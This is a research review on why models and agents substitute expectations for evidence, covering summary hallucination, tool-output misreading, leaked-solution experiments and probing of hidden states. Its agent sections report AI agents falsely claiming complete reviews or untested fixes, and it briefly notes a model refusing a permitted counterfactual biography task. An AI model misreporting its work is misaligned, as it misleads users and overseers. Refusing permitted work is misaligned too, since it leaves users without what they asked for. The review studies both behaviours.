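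Memory does not cause every failure after a swap. A model that could only copy words from the passage almost never gave the original answer. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. The swaps also make some passages harder to read. People found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals.

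Training had a large effect on how much the models relied on memory. Models trained with poorly matched passages, which often lacked the answer, gave the original answer more often, which is reasonable to learn if passages are unreliable. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Larger models relied on memory more, as the larger VLMs did in the tests by Vo and colleagues. The ratio on familiar answers rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) later reported that 2% to 15% of memorization remained when researchers altered every passage a model received.

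A summary can leave out a detail that a question would force the model to give. The same swap would still work on summaries, as in the metformin example. One could change "Mr Juncker" to "Mr Okafor" in the article and check which name appears in the summary.

### Biographies of the wrong person

He and colleagues ran a similar swap on longer texts in 2025. They gave models a list of claims and asked for a biography that included all of them and nothing else. For example, the ordinary version lists claims about Erwin Schrödinger's physics under his own name, and the counterfactual version replaces his name with Oscar Wilde's in both the request and the claims. Each version has 111 biographies with about 20 claims each.

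The score is F1, which here combines the share of the biography's claims that the list supports with the share of the list that the biography covers.

| Model | F1 with the real person | F1 with another person's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1 | 1.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 23.7 |

The two versions of the task differ only in the name, so the drop shows that conflict with stored knowledge matters, but it doesn't show how often that knowledge causes errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.0 because it consistently refused to write biographies it considered false. A refusal is a failure to follow the instructions, but it doesn't replace the listed facts with typical ones. The other models' scores could also reflect refusals, omitted claims or corrections, as well as real facts about Wilde. Counting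 the real facts separately, as Longpre and colleagues did, would show how often the models answered from stored knowledge. All five models are also old by now.

Training again made a large difference. He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to stick to the claims it was given, partly by removing some claims from a list and rewarding the response that matched the shorter list. This raised its score on the counterfactual biographies from 23.7 to 81.0.

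### Measuring additions in newer summaries

The same benchmark includes a summarisation task based on XSum. The models received about 31 claims from each article and could choose which to use, so they were not penalised for omissions. GPT-4o failed to keep entirely to the supplied claims in 16% of summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23% and Llama 3.1 8B in 46%. He and colleagues emphasise that even the best models hallucinate in over 70% of outputs, but that figure comes from the tasks that require every claim, where a single omission makes an output count as a failure.

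In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) got a lower rate for Llama 3.1 8B on XSum articles. They had the model summarise the articles themselves and used GPT-4o to label unfaithful passages, which it found in 25% of summaries. Neither 25% nor 46% is a fixed property of the model, and the gap may come from the form of the input, the length of the summaries or the automatic judge.

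The judge in the study by Huang and colleagues was GPT-4o, and a good many of its labels are probably wrong. Si and colleagues tested how well models detect unfaithful claims across 12 tasks, and GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, with 74.9 on the XSum portion. OpenAI's o3 averaged 82.1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 84.4 when it reasoned before answering. Si and colleagues' own detector, with only 8 billion parameters, outperformed both o3 and GPT-5.2. These scores measure how well a model checks claims, and a good checker could still add unsupported facts to its own summaries.

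Both sets of summarisation rates come from comparing the output with the source. Neither includes a run in which the source is missing or has different content, so they don't isolate the effect of the prior.

### Narrow findings that become general claims

Some summaries add no new name or number but claim more than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

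- a result about particular participants becomes a statement about a whole category
- a result in the past tense moves into the present
- a description of a result becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

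When summarizing 100 medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusion in 48 summaries and Llama 3.3 70B in 71, compared with 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Careless rewording would sometimes narrow a conclusion instead. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted conclusions (60%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 broad ones (15%), so its errors clearly tend toward broadening. Claude 2, an older model, broadened 11% and narrowed 12% in a set of 200 abstracts, which looks like random error.

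Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies often led to more broadened conclusions. The number rose from 29 to 67 for DeepSeek and from 48 to 61 for ChatGPT-4o, though it fell from 14 to 8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also compared model summaries of full medical articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

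This tendency could reflect a prior about how science writing sounds. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, note that scientists often write sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". A model can pick up that style without drawing on any stored facts about dulaglutide. Replacing the drug's name with an invented one would help test this. If the model still described the drug as safe and effective, stored facts about it could not be the reason.

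The effect of temperature suggests that the prior towards broad wording is often weak. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Low temperatures favour the most probable wording, so a strong prior should have made broad conclusions more common at 0. Peters and Chin-Yee measured a consistent tendency to overstate, but they did not test its cause.

### Why a model adds anything

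The XSum references offer a simple explanation for many additions. If they usually contain full names that the articles lack, a model gets better at predicting them by supplying full names. The references explain why a model adds a first name for Mr Juncker at all, and stored knowledge explains why it adds "Jean-Claude". A model that had learned to add first names but had no stored knowledge of Juncker would make one up. Better training summaries could therefore stop both models from adding names without changing their stored knowledge.

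Readers' preferences could create the same habit. Maynez and colleagues argue that additions to a summary are acceptable when they are true and improve it, and Cao and colleagues say that background facts can help readers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones, which would teach models to overstate. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, the model is doing what its training rewarded, and telling it that the user wants only what the source contains might help more than improving its reading comprehension.

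Other errors are mix-ups of details in the source. In a dialogue from the study by Huang and colleagues, Pam asks Robert to pick up balloons, and he tells her to text him the address of the store. In one summary, Robert provides the address. Nothing about the names Pam and Robert makes that version more typical, so a mix-up is a better explanation than a bias towards what is typical. Preventing additions can even produce more mix-ups. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, the model that could copy words from the article added outside information least often but misrepresented the article most often. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* describes a similar problem with replacing unsupported names with names from the source. When the source contains no correct replacement, the new name attaches the wrong person to the event.

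*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has written "Former goalkeeper" and assigns "Jeremy" a higher probability as the next word than "Nicky", the name the source supports. The paper's method penalises any candidate word that the source doesn't support, so its success doesn't show why "Jeremy" was more probable. Context-aware decoding targets the model's prior expectations more specifically, by contrasting its probabilities with and without the source.

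### How far to trust the labels

Most of these measurements depend on someone deciding whether a summary is faithful. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human annotators apply this rule. They had five language models judge every sentence in the summaries of four benchmarks, then combined the verdicts both by the strict rule and by averaging. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging.

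On two benchmarks, the human labels correlated better with the average than with the strict rule for all five judges. On the other two, this was true for three of the five. Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm drops the strict score to 0 but barely changes the average. To check this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the judges' error rates were too low to explain the result.

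The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful although all five judges objected to at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the "faithful" summaries, depending on the benchmark. In a manual review of 78 such sentences, 61 were unfaithful. The review was small, but it suggests that on the worst benchmark a sizeable share of the "faithful" summaries contain an error.

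Such labels miss cases like a single invented drug in an otherwise accurate clinical summary, so error rates based on them are probably too low. This problem affects the older XSum studies less because their annotators marked individual words or entities. Cao and colleagues' annotators also agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). The problem affects Si and colleagues' detection scores more because their test draws on LLM-AggreFact, which also supplied the benchmark with the 40% figure. A detector can lose points there for correctly rejecting a summary that has one unsupported sentence.

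## Agents that misread or misreport tool outputs

An agent can go wrong at more points than a summarising model, which receives its whole source at once. The agent gathers its evidence through a series of tool calls, then reports what it did and found. The same false sentence in a report can come from a result the agent misread, ignored or never received, or from a check it never ran.

### From the request to the report

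*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches an archive of 17,807 historical documents. A user might ask it how many date from 1920.

1. The model writes a request that names the search tool and the year. It could also skip the search and answer from what it expects the archive to hold.
2. The program that runs the agent, called the harness, carries out the search. The archive has 4,772 matching documents, but the tool fetches at most 20.
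3. A formatter, the code that turns a tool's result into text, prints "Found 20 document(s)" and lists them. The model receives only this text.
4. The model interprets the text and chooses its next action. It may misread the text, or read it correctly and carry on as it would have done anyway.
5. After the last call, the model writes its report. The earlier results are usually still in its context, but it can write what such reports normally contain without checking them.

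A model can substitute what it expects for what it observed when it writes a tool request, interprets the result or writes the report. Ordinary code can also lose the evidence after the model sends the request and before it reads the result. A full record of the run can show which of these four errors happened.

| What happened | What the record shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the result | The result reached the model, which then stated it wrongly | A folder listing shows ten files and the report gives 14 |
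| The agent read the result but did not use it | The result reached the model, which carried on as before | The help text offers a complete solution and the agent never requests it |
| The result never reached the model | The tool had the fact but the text left it out | The output mentions 20 documents and the archive has 4,772 |
| The agent never did the work | No tool call matches the report | The report covers a file that the agent never opened |

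A model can't override a tool result it never received, so such cases belong with those where the available evidence doesn't answer the question. An agent that falsely claims to have read a file is overriding evidence, because its context normally includes a list of its tool calls, which contradicts the claim.

### Results that agents read wrongly

The folder listing comes from a session that Yang and colleagues studied. An agent added four task files to a folder of six and reported 14 pending tasks. Nothing makes 14 the typical answer, so the agent probably miscounted.

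Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found many errors of this kind. They gave agents a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions, most with options that differ only in the last digit. The simulator writes its results to a report, and an agent can also have it write chosen values to a second file, which shows more digits. The researchers either pasted the report into the agent's context or saved it as a file with a table of contents. When the report was saved as a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs and mostly answered from the second file.

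In one of these runs, GPT-5.1 read a pH of 2.75065 in its own file and chose the option 2.750. The right answer, 2.751, was in a report it had not opened. When truncating and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the truncated value 26 out of 35 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35.

The simulator always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' calls and see where each answer went wrong. GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often with the saved report (62.5% of runs) as with the pasted one (65.0%). But once the right value had appeared in its context, it answered with that value 82.4% of the time with the saved report and 95.3% with the pasted one. When the researchers froze a set of simulations and changed only whether the report was saved or pasted, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 61.8% with the saved report and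 71.2% with the pasted one.

An instruction to take the answer from the report helped, but an instruction to round correctly did not. With the first instruction, GPT-5.2 gave the right value 98.8% of the time once it had seen that value. The choice of file therefore mattered more than any general inability to round.

These agents did not report the tool's result correctly, but their errors do not meet the second condition of the three-part test. A model that had never run the simulation would have no reason to prefer 2.750 to 2.751. The agents cut off digits more often when the wrong option matched the start of the printed number (72% of cases) than when the two used different notation (39%), which suggests that they were matching strings of digits.

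In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) measured the priors of seven models by having them answer each question once from memory alone and once with tools alone. When the two answers differed, they asked the model to settle the conflict. When only the tool's answer was right, GPT-4o kept its wrong answer from memory 41.9% of the time. When only the answer from memory was right, it gave up that answer 41.7% of the time. If GPT-4o were pulled towards its prior, it would have kept wrong answers from memory far more often than it gave up correct ones. It seems instead to have had trouble telling which answer was better.

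A smaller model, Watt 8B, did lean towards memory. It wrongly kept its own answer in 51.4% of cases and never wrongly switched to the tool's. But this may have been sensible, because the model got poor results from its tools. When exactly one of its two answers was right, that answer came from memory about 80% of the time. These models are old, and the percentages are rough because Cheng and colleagues define them as rates among conflicts but later discuss them as shares of all outputs.

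### Evidence that agents see and pass over

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. For Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs), they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as sending messages through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

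On Terminal-Bench, the three models compared came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in 37% to 50%. On SWE-Bench Verified, they used it in 6% to 17% of runs. In AppWorld, they saw the command in over 90% of runs but used it in under 7%. The open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, saw it in 97.5% of runs and called it in 0.5%.

These counts define both finding and using a solution loosely. An agent "found" the file if its name appeared in a listing, and "used" it if any later command mentioned it. Some agents may not have noticed one name among many. That explanation is less likely in AppWorld, where the help text explained what the command did.

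An agent might also avoid a leaked solution because using it looks like cheating. To check for deliberate avoidance, the researchers had a judge model read the reasoning of two of the agents in the three turns after each sighting. In the runs that left the solution unused, the judge found no agent that suspected a trap. The agent stated a preference for its own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs, depending on the agent and benchmark, and never mentioned the solution in 50% to 99.6%. However, the judge had no separate category for worries about cheating, and an agent might have such a worry without writing it down.

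The file names are better evidence against this explanation. When the researchers put the solution in a file called "README.md", which agents routinely open, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same as the 37.1% for "solution.sh". A README file doesn't look like a leak, so an agent worried about cheating should have used it more often. On SWE-Bench Verified, giving the file a name with an instruction to read it first worked no better than calling it "SOLUTION.md". The Terminal-Bench prompt also included an instruction to investigate every file the agents found, which covered the solution.

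More reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b use more of the solutions it came across on Terminal-Bench, from 18% with little reasoning to 46% with a lot. Engländer and colleagues argue that deliberate avoidance would not produce this increase. When the task told the model to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, but that result fits both inattention and deliberate avoidance, because the instruction could have drawn the model's attention to the file or given it permission to use it. Concern about cheating may explain some of the unused solutions, but inattention better explains most of them.

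These runs resemble prior-driven errors in that the agents mostly did what they would have done without the solution. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b completed 43.1% of tasks with a solution available and 40.5% without one. But the prior here concerns what to do next rather than what is true, so the three-part test applies only loosely.

Two results suggest that agents were following learned routines. In one setup on SWE-Bench Verified, adding a dedicated file editor, a standard tool for coding agents, cut gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17.4% of runs to 11.3%, although the model saw the file just as often. In AppWorld, a model trained on AppWorld tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for one trained on a broader range of tasks. The researchers also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to unexpected findings, but none made them use the solution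 more often.

Agents that operate websites and apps often receive each screen as a screenshot and as text describing the page's structure. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides these agents' errors into misperceptions, such as seeing a button that isn't there, and faulty reasoning, such as choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own analysis. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can read the screenshot correctly but follow the text instead.

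In one example, the researchers changed a control's label in the page structure to "Budget Truck" while the screen still showed "Reservations". Given only the screenshot, seven models read such labels correctly 85% to 93% of the time. When also given the page structure, they reported the altered text for 30% to 75% of the labels they had read correctly. GPT-5.4 did so for 51%. People given both inputs followed the altered text only 3% of the time.

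The same conflict occurs without tampering when a page changes between the capture of its structure and the screenshot. On clocks, counters and tickers from live websites, four open models gave the outdated value 38% to 88% of the time, although this test had only 42 cases. The models rarely made this mistake when the text described the control instead of giving an old copy of its value.

A single misreading could make an agent fail a whole task. In web tasks that needed at least two steps, three open models failed at least 97% of the time after following altered text on the first screen, even though every later screen was accurate. Telling GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as authoritative cut its rate of following the altered text from 51% to 5% when it only had to answer a question. A similar instruction barely helped the open models when they had to click on something, because they chose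 what to click from the list of labels in the page structure.

These errors also fail the second condition, because the competing answer comes from another part of the input instead of stored knowledge. No model would guess "Budget Truck" without seeing it somewhere. The results do show that a model can perceive a detail correctly and still base its answer on something else.

### Results that never reach the model

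The agent with 20 documents could not have found the other 4,752 by reading more carefully. In the same system, one tool's output read "Searched the FULL text", although the tool searched only the first million characters of each field. It missed a word that first appeared at character 1,000,072 of one transcript, and its output gave the agent no reason to look further.

Jeffries tested how much such wording matters by giving Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results in two versions, one with the omission and one with the details restored. The table shows how often their answers overstated the evidence. Each percentage is based on 120 answers.

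| What the output left out | Incomplete wording | Complete wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched in total | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The complete wording sometimes also included instructions on how to treat the added details, so the improvement may not come from the facts alone. Even so, most of the errors in the first three rows came from the tool's output. An agent that repeats "Searched the FULL text" accurately reports what the tool returned, even though the statement is false.

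A second model that checks the answer against the same output has the same problem. For the first three kinds of omission, Jeffries showed three checking models 30 false answers. Each model accepted all 30 when given the incomplete output and rejected all 30 when given the complete output.

The model's expectations still play some part. When an output begins "Found 20 document(s)", the archive may hold more than 20, so a model that gives 20 as the total has assumed that the search returned everything. That assumption is plausible because it is usually true of short result lists. The agents avoided this error in 38% of answers, for example by saying only how many documents the search had returned.

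The errors in the ID cases are harder to attribute to the tool, because complete wording in its output made little difference. The user asked for the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only a document number and a link. Even when the output labelled the document number as such, only 7 of 120 answers said the scan number was missing. Agents instead gave the document number, or part of the link, as the scan number.

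As with metformin in the clinical summary, the model filled in something missing from the evidence, but here it used a number from the output instead of a fact from its weights. It may have expected the search result to contain whatever the user had asked for. Running the same question with no ID of any kind in the output would help test this, since a model with a strong expectation might then invent a number.

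### Reports of work that agents did not do

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review folders of documents or code and report the scope of their review. All the files in a folder fit into each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

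In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%. The share that misled the user, through a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompts contained no opinion for the agents to echo, so these errors differ from those of coding agents that agree with a user's false claim.

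The false claims also hid real failures. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work.

The record of the agent's tool calls shows which files it opened, so the first condition of the three-part test holds. There is also some evidence for the third condition. Agents that had seen under 10% of the material were about as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it. We would expect this if agents end a review with the sentence that usually ends one, whatever their record shows. But the runs also differed in model and task, so the comparison does not show what the same agent would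 have written with a different record.

The problem is also common in everyday coding. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions. They separately classified 339 claims that users had objected to and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved and 13% misstated what it had observed or done. This sample includes only errors that users noticed, so the mix may differ for others.

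In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user, "This ensures tables exist". The code discarded every command it was meant to run, because each one began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had seen its own edit but had not tested it, and it reported the effect that such an edit normally has. Overstatements like this are plausible examples of prior-driven errors in which the available evidence doesn't show what happened.

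Agents can also do the work and then report it wrongly. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) took research papers that AI agents had written and checked their numbers against the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported results, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run, and the other six did not appear at all.

This count is weaker evidence of mix-ups than it seems. The files contain so many numbers that 88% of deliberately wrong values, made by slightly shifting reported numbers, also matched a number in the files. At that rate, about 47 of 53 invented numbers would match by chance.

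The individual cases are more convincing. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another error presented the result of a single run as an average over three. These errors resemble the dialogue summary that said the wrong person provided the address. They would suggest that the agent relied on a prior if the misplaced numbers tended to match the result it was looking for, but the labels record only where each number came from.

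Other discrepancies in these papers look more like cases where the agent reported what it expected. The judge model that graded the papers flagged one for reporting 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, and another for reporting ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. An agent would make errors like these if it wrote its paper from the original plan instead of the logs. In that case, the expectation would have come from earlier in the run, not from the model's training.

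### Training that rewards looking finished

Developers have reported similar behaviour in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include measurements of false claims that a task is complete. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helpers it delegates work to, without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding.

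When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in the file reviews, the models more often opened every file. But delegation did not solve the problem. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete misled the user.

Training may be partly responsible. A grader that sees only the final report cannot tell whether the work was done or just convincingly claimed, and it may give a lower score to a model that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training tasks may be so easy that models always do the work they report. A model could then learn merely to report completion, and this would not become apparent until it was given tasks long enough that the work takes a lot of effort. Their experiments did not test either explanation.

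Two cases make the first explanation more plausible. When an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI attributed them to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model that was trained to simulate tool outputs and learned to add assurances of success. This raised its scores from a judge model without making the outputs more accurate.

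It is less clear how to fix this. OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

An explanation based on training is compatible with one based on the model's prior, because rewarding reports of complete reviews strengthens the prior towards writing them. It is still unclear whether the agent misses the gap in its record, or detects it and writes the usual claim anyway.

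Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the record of the work that preceded it. The detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when the researchers simply asked the same model to find them. The records therefore contain enough information for a model to spot most of these errors. But the detector had guidance on what to look for, so its success doesn't show that the reporting agents had noticed the problems themselves.

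None of these studies applies the full three-part test to an agent's report. The false claims of complete reviews come closest, and the overstated coding results could plausibly qualify. The cut-off digits and altered labels do not qualify, because the model would not have expected those particular answers.

Researchers could test this directly by pausing an agent just before it reports and making three copies of the session. The first would keep the true record, in which some files are unopened, the second would show that the agent opened every file, and the third would have no record of opened files. If all three copies claimed a complete review, the claim would not depend on the record. The researchers could then ask the first copy to list the files it had opened. A correct list would show that the agent could tell from its record that the review was incomplete, so pressure to look finished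 would explain the false claim better than a failure to read the evidence.

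## Whether the evidence is lost or overruled inside the model

The three-part test cannot show whether a VLM that calls a blue banana yellow missed the colour or registered it and still answered from its prior. The same uncertainty applies to an agent that reports a complete review after leaving files unopened. The two explanations call for different fixes, since a better vision encoder would help a model that misses the colour but would do little for one that already registers it.

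To tell the two explanations apart, researchers examine hidden states, the vectors that a model computes at each layer.

### Reading and replacing hidden states

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's hidden states. To build one for colour, they run the model on many photos, save the vector from one layer for each photo and label it with the colour shown. They then test the probe on new photos, including those the model gets wrong. If the probe correctly outputs "blue" where the model answers "yellow", that layer contained information about the colour. A common score is the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

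The logit lens needs no training. Researchers apply the matrix that normally produces the final logits to the vector from an earlier layer, which gives an answer as if the model had stopped there. For the blue banana, the logits for "yellow" and "blue" might be 4 and 2 at layer 10, 5 and 6 at layer 14, and 9 and 12 at the end. Readings from early layers can be misleading, because training fits the matrix to the last layer and earlier layers may hold the same information in another form.

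Neither method shows that the information affects the answer. Activation patching tests this by replacing hidden states in one run with those from another:

1. Run the model on a photo of an ordinary yellow banana and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Run it on the blue banana with the same question.
3. At the chosen layer, overwrite the states of this run with the saved ones and let the remaining layers continue.
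4. Compare the answer with the one the model gives without the replacement.

If the answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the replaced states influence it. Researchers can also replace only the states at the image tokens, or only those at the last position, to find where in the sequence the information is.

### The blue banana in ten models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used all three methods on ten open VLMs, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Their pictures came from Visual-Counterfact and included 493 recoloured objects. With the logit lens, they compared the visible colour with the usual one at every layer to find the crossover, the first layer at which the visible colour takes a stable lead. The average crossover came between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model.

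An early crossover did not make a model reliable. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2 had crossovers at similar depths (60% and 66%), but the visible colour led at the last layer in 96% of pictures for LLaVA-OneVision and only 58% for InternVL2. Larger versions of the weaker models did better. The share rose to 87% in the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2, and from 75% in the smallest Qwen2-VL to 96% in the largest.

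The researchers then tested whether models encoded the colour more weakly when they failed. For each object, they measured the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured picture and those for the normal one, at a layer before the crossover. If a model had not encoded the blue, its states for the two pictures would be similar and the distance would be small. They divided the average distance in successes by the average in failures. Weak encoding in the failures would push this ratio well above 1, but it ranged from 0.81 to 1.20. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of those the failures had the larger distance. The distance was barely better than guessing at predicting whether a model would follow a particular picture (AUC 0.528).

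Probe results supported the same conclusion. In the seven smaller models, the probes reached an AUC of at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and at least 0.98 by the middle. Their confidence was about the same on failures as on successes.

These results would be hard to explain if the models received no colour information. They are weaker evidence that the failing models had encoded "blue", because the distance captures any difference between the two pictures. A state that encoded only that the banana looked odd could score as high as one that encoded that it was blue. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test.

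The labels for success and failure are also doubtful for some models. They depend on which of the two colours has the higher logit at the last layer, even if the model is about to write another word. For InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the visible colour ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens, so these models were probably about to start a sentence with a word such as "The". By this measure, InternVL2 failed on 212 of the 493 pictures, or 43%. Yet in a later test on 293 of the same pictures, it named the visible colour 83.6% of the time. InternVL2 may therefore have answered correctly on many of the pictures labelled as failures.

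Across the seven smaller models, the success rate correlated at 0.847 with the size of the visible colour's final lead over the usual one, but at only 0.198 with the strength of encoding. A picture counts as a success when that lead is positive, so the first correlation, one of the paper's strongest, follows almost from the definition and adds little.

### What patching and steering add

The patching experiment tested nine of the models on 100 recoloured pictures each. Replacing the states at every position, at a layer near the crossover, flipped 60% to 84% of outputs from the visible colour to the usual one. Replacing only the image tokens produced 70% to 100% of this effect, and replacing only the text tokens produced almost none. Replacing only the last position flipped at most 1% of outputs. At that depth, the answer still depended on information that later layers would take from the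 image tokens, although the logit lens already showed a leading colour at the last position.

This shows that the image tokens drive correct answers. It does not explain the wrong ones, because the replacement states came from a photo of a yellow banana, for which the visible and the usual colour are the same. None of the 900 runs flipped towards the visible colour, but nothing in the experiment could have pushed them that way. A more direct test would start from pictures for which the model wrongly outputs "yellow" and patch in states from a run in which it correctly outputs "blue", for example on a blue balloon.

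Lietzow and colleagues did patch in both directions. They kept the recoloured picture fixed and changed only the question, from the colour of the strawberry "here" to its colour "usually". They measured each patch with a restoration score:

restoration = (patched − target) ÷ (source − target)

Each term is the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the visible one. The target run receives the patch, and the source run supplies it. Suppose the usual colour is red, the visible colour is blue, and the difference is 4 in the "usually" run and −6 in the "here" run. If a patch from the "here" run changes the difference in the "usually" run to −1, the score is (−1 − 4) ÷ (−6 − 4), or 0.5.

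Patching the last position could switch the answer in either direction, mostly in the second half of the network. States from the "here" run began to flip most answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than states from the "usually" run. The usual colour depended on a small set of attention heads. The model could therefore get both colours from the same picture, and the question determined which one it gave. But the researchers kept only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly, so they studied only cases in which it chose correctly between the two colours.

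If a model encodes the colour but fails to use it, strengthening the colour signal might correct the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested this on three of the smaller models using steering. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for recoloured and normal pictures and added it at every position. They also tried a version that adjusts many separate features of the states. At the best layer for each model, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points. In the best case, steering corrected 14 of InternVL2's 48 wrong answers and made 3 right answers wrong.

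Steering worked best in early layers and added 0.3 points or less at InternVL2's crossover layer. This result doesn't favour arbitration over poor encoding. The researchers suggest that steering has to act before the competition between the two answers develops, which is possible, but boosting an early colour signal would also help if the signal had been too weak to begin with.

The evidence also comes from edited pictures and rests mainly on colour. The researchers tested relative size too, but the results for "Which is bigger?" and "Which is smaller?" agreed only about half the time, which they took as a sign that the models were partly matching keywords. The results may not carry over to a detail as small as a dog's fifth leg, which a model might lose long before any arbitration.

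### Counts that a probe can read and the model gets wrong

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hidden states contain correct counts that the model does not output. The researchers showed four small vision-language models pictures of one to nine objects on a white background, along with photos from a counting benchmark. On the simple pictures, accuracy ranged from 24% to 92%, depending on the model and the set of pictures. The researchers then trained one probe to read the true count from the hidden states and another to read the count the model would give.

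Most types of probe recovered the true count with an F1 score above 80%. They performed best in earlier layers than the probes for the model's own answer did. The researchers also compared the directions in the hidden states that the two probes relied on, using a measure that runs from 0, when the directions are at right angles, to 1, when they coincide. The more flexible probes scored close to 0 and the linear ones somewhat higher. The hidden states thus seemed to represent the true count largely separately from the model's answer.

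To check whether these directions affect the output, the researchers pushed the hidden state of one model, InternVL2-1B, away from the direction for its wrong count and towards the direction for the right one. Accuracy on one set of pictures rose from about 27% to 46%, while pushes in random directions did not help, so the direction does influence the answer. But the researchers had to know the right count to choose the push, so the result doesn't show that the model could have found that count unaided.

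These pictures show scattered shapes, which have no typical count, so the gap between what a probe can read and what the model outputs can arise without any prior. Finding "blue" in the hidden states of a model that says the banana is "yellow" therefore shows that the error arose after encoding, but not that the prior caused it. Better evidence for the prior is that the wrong answer is so often the typical one.

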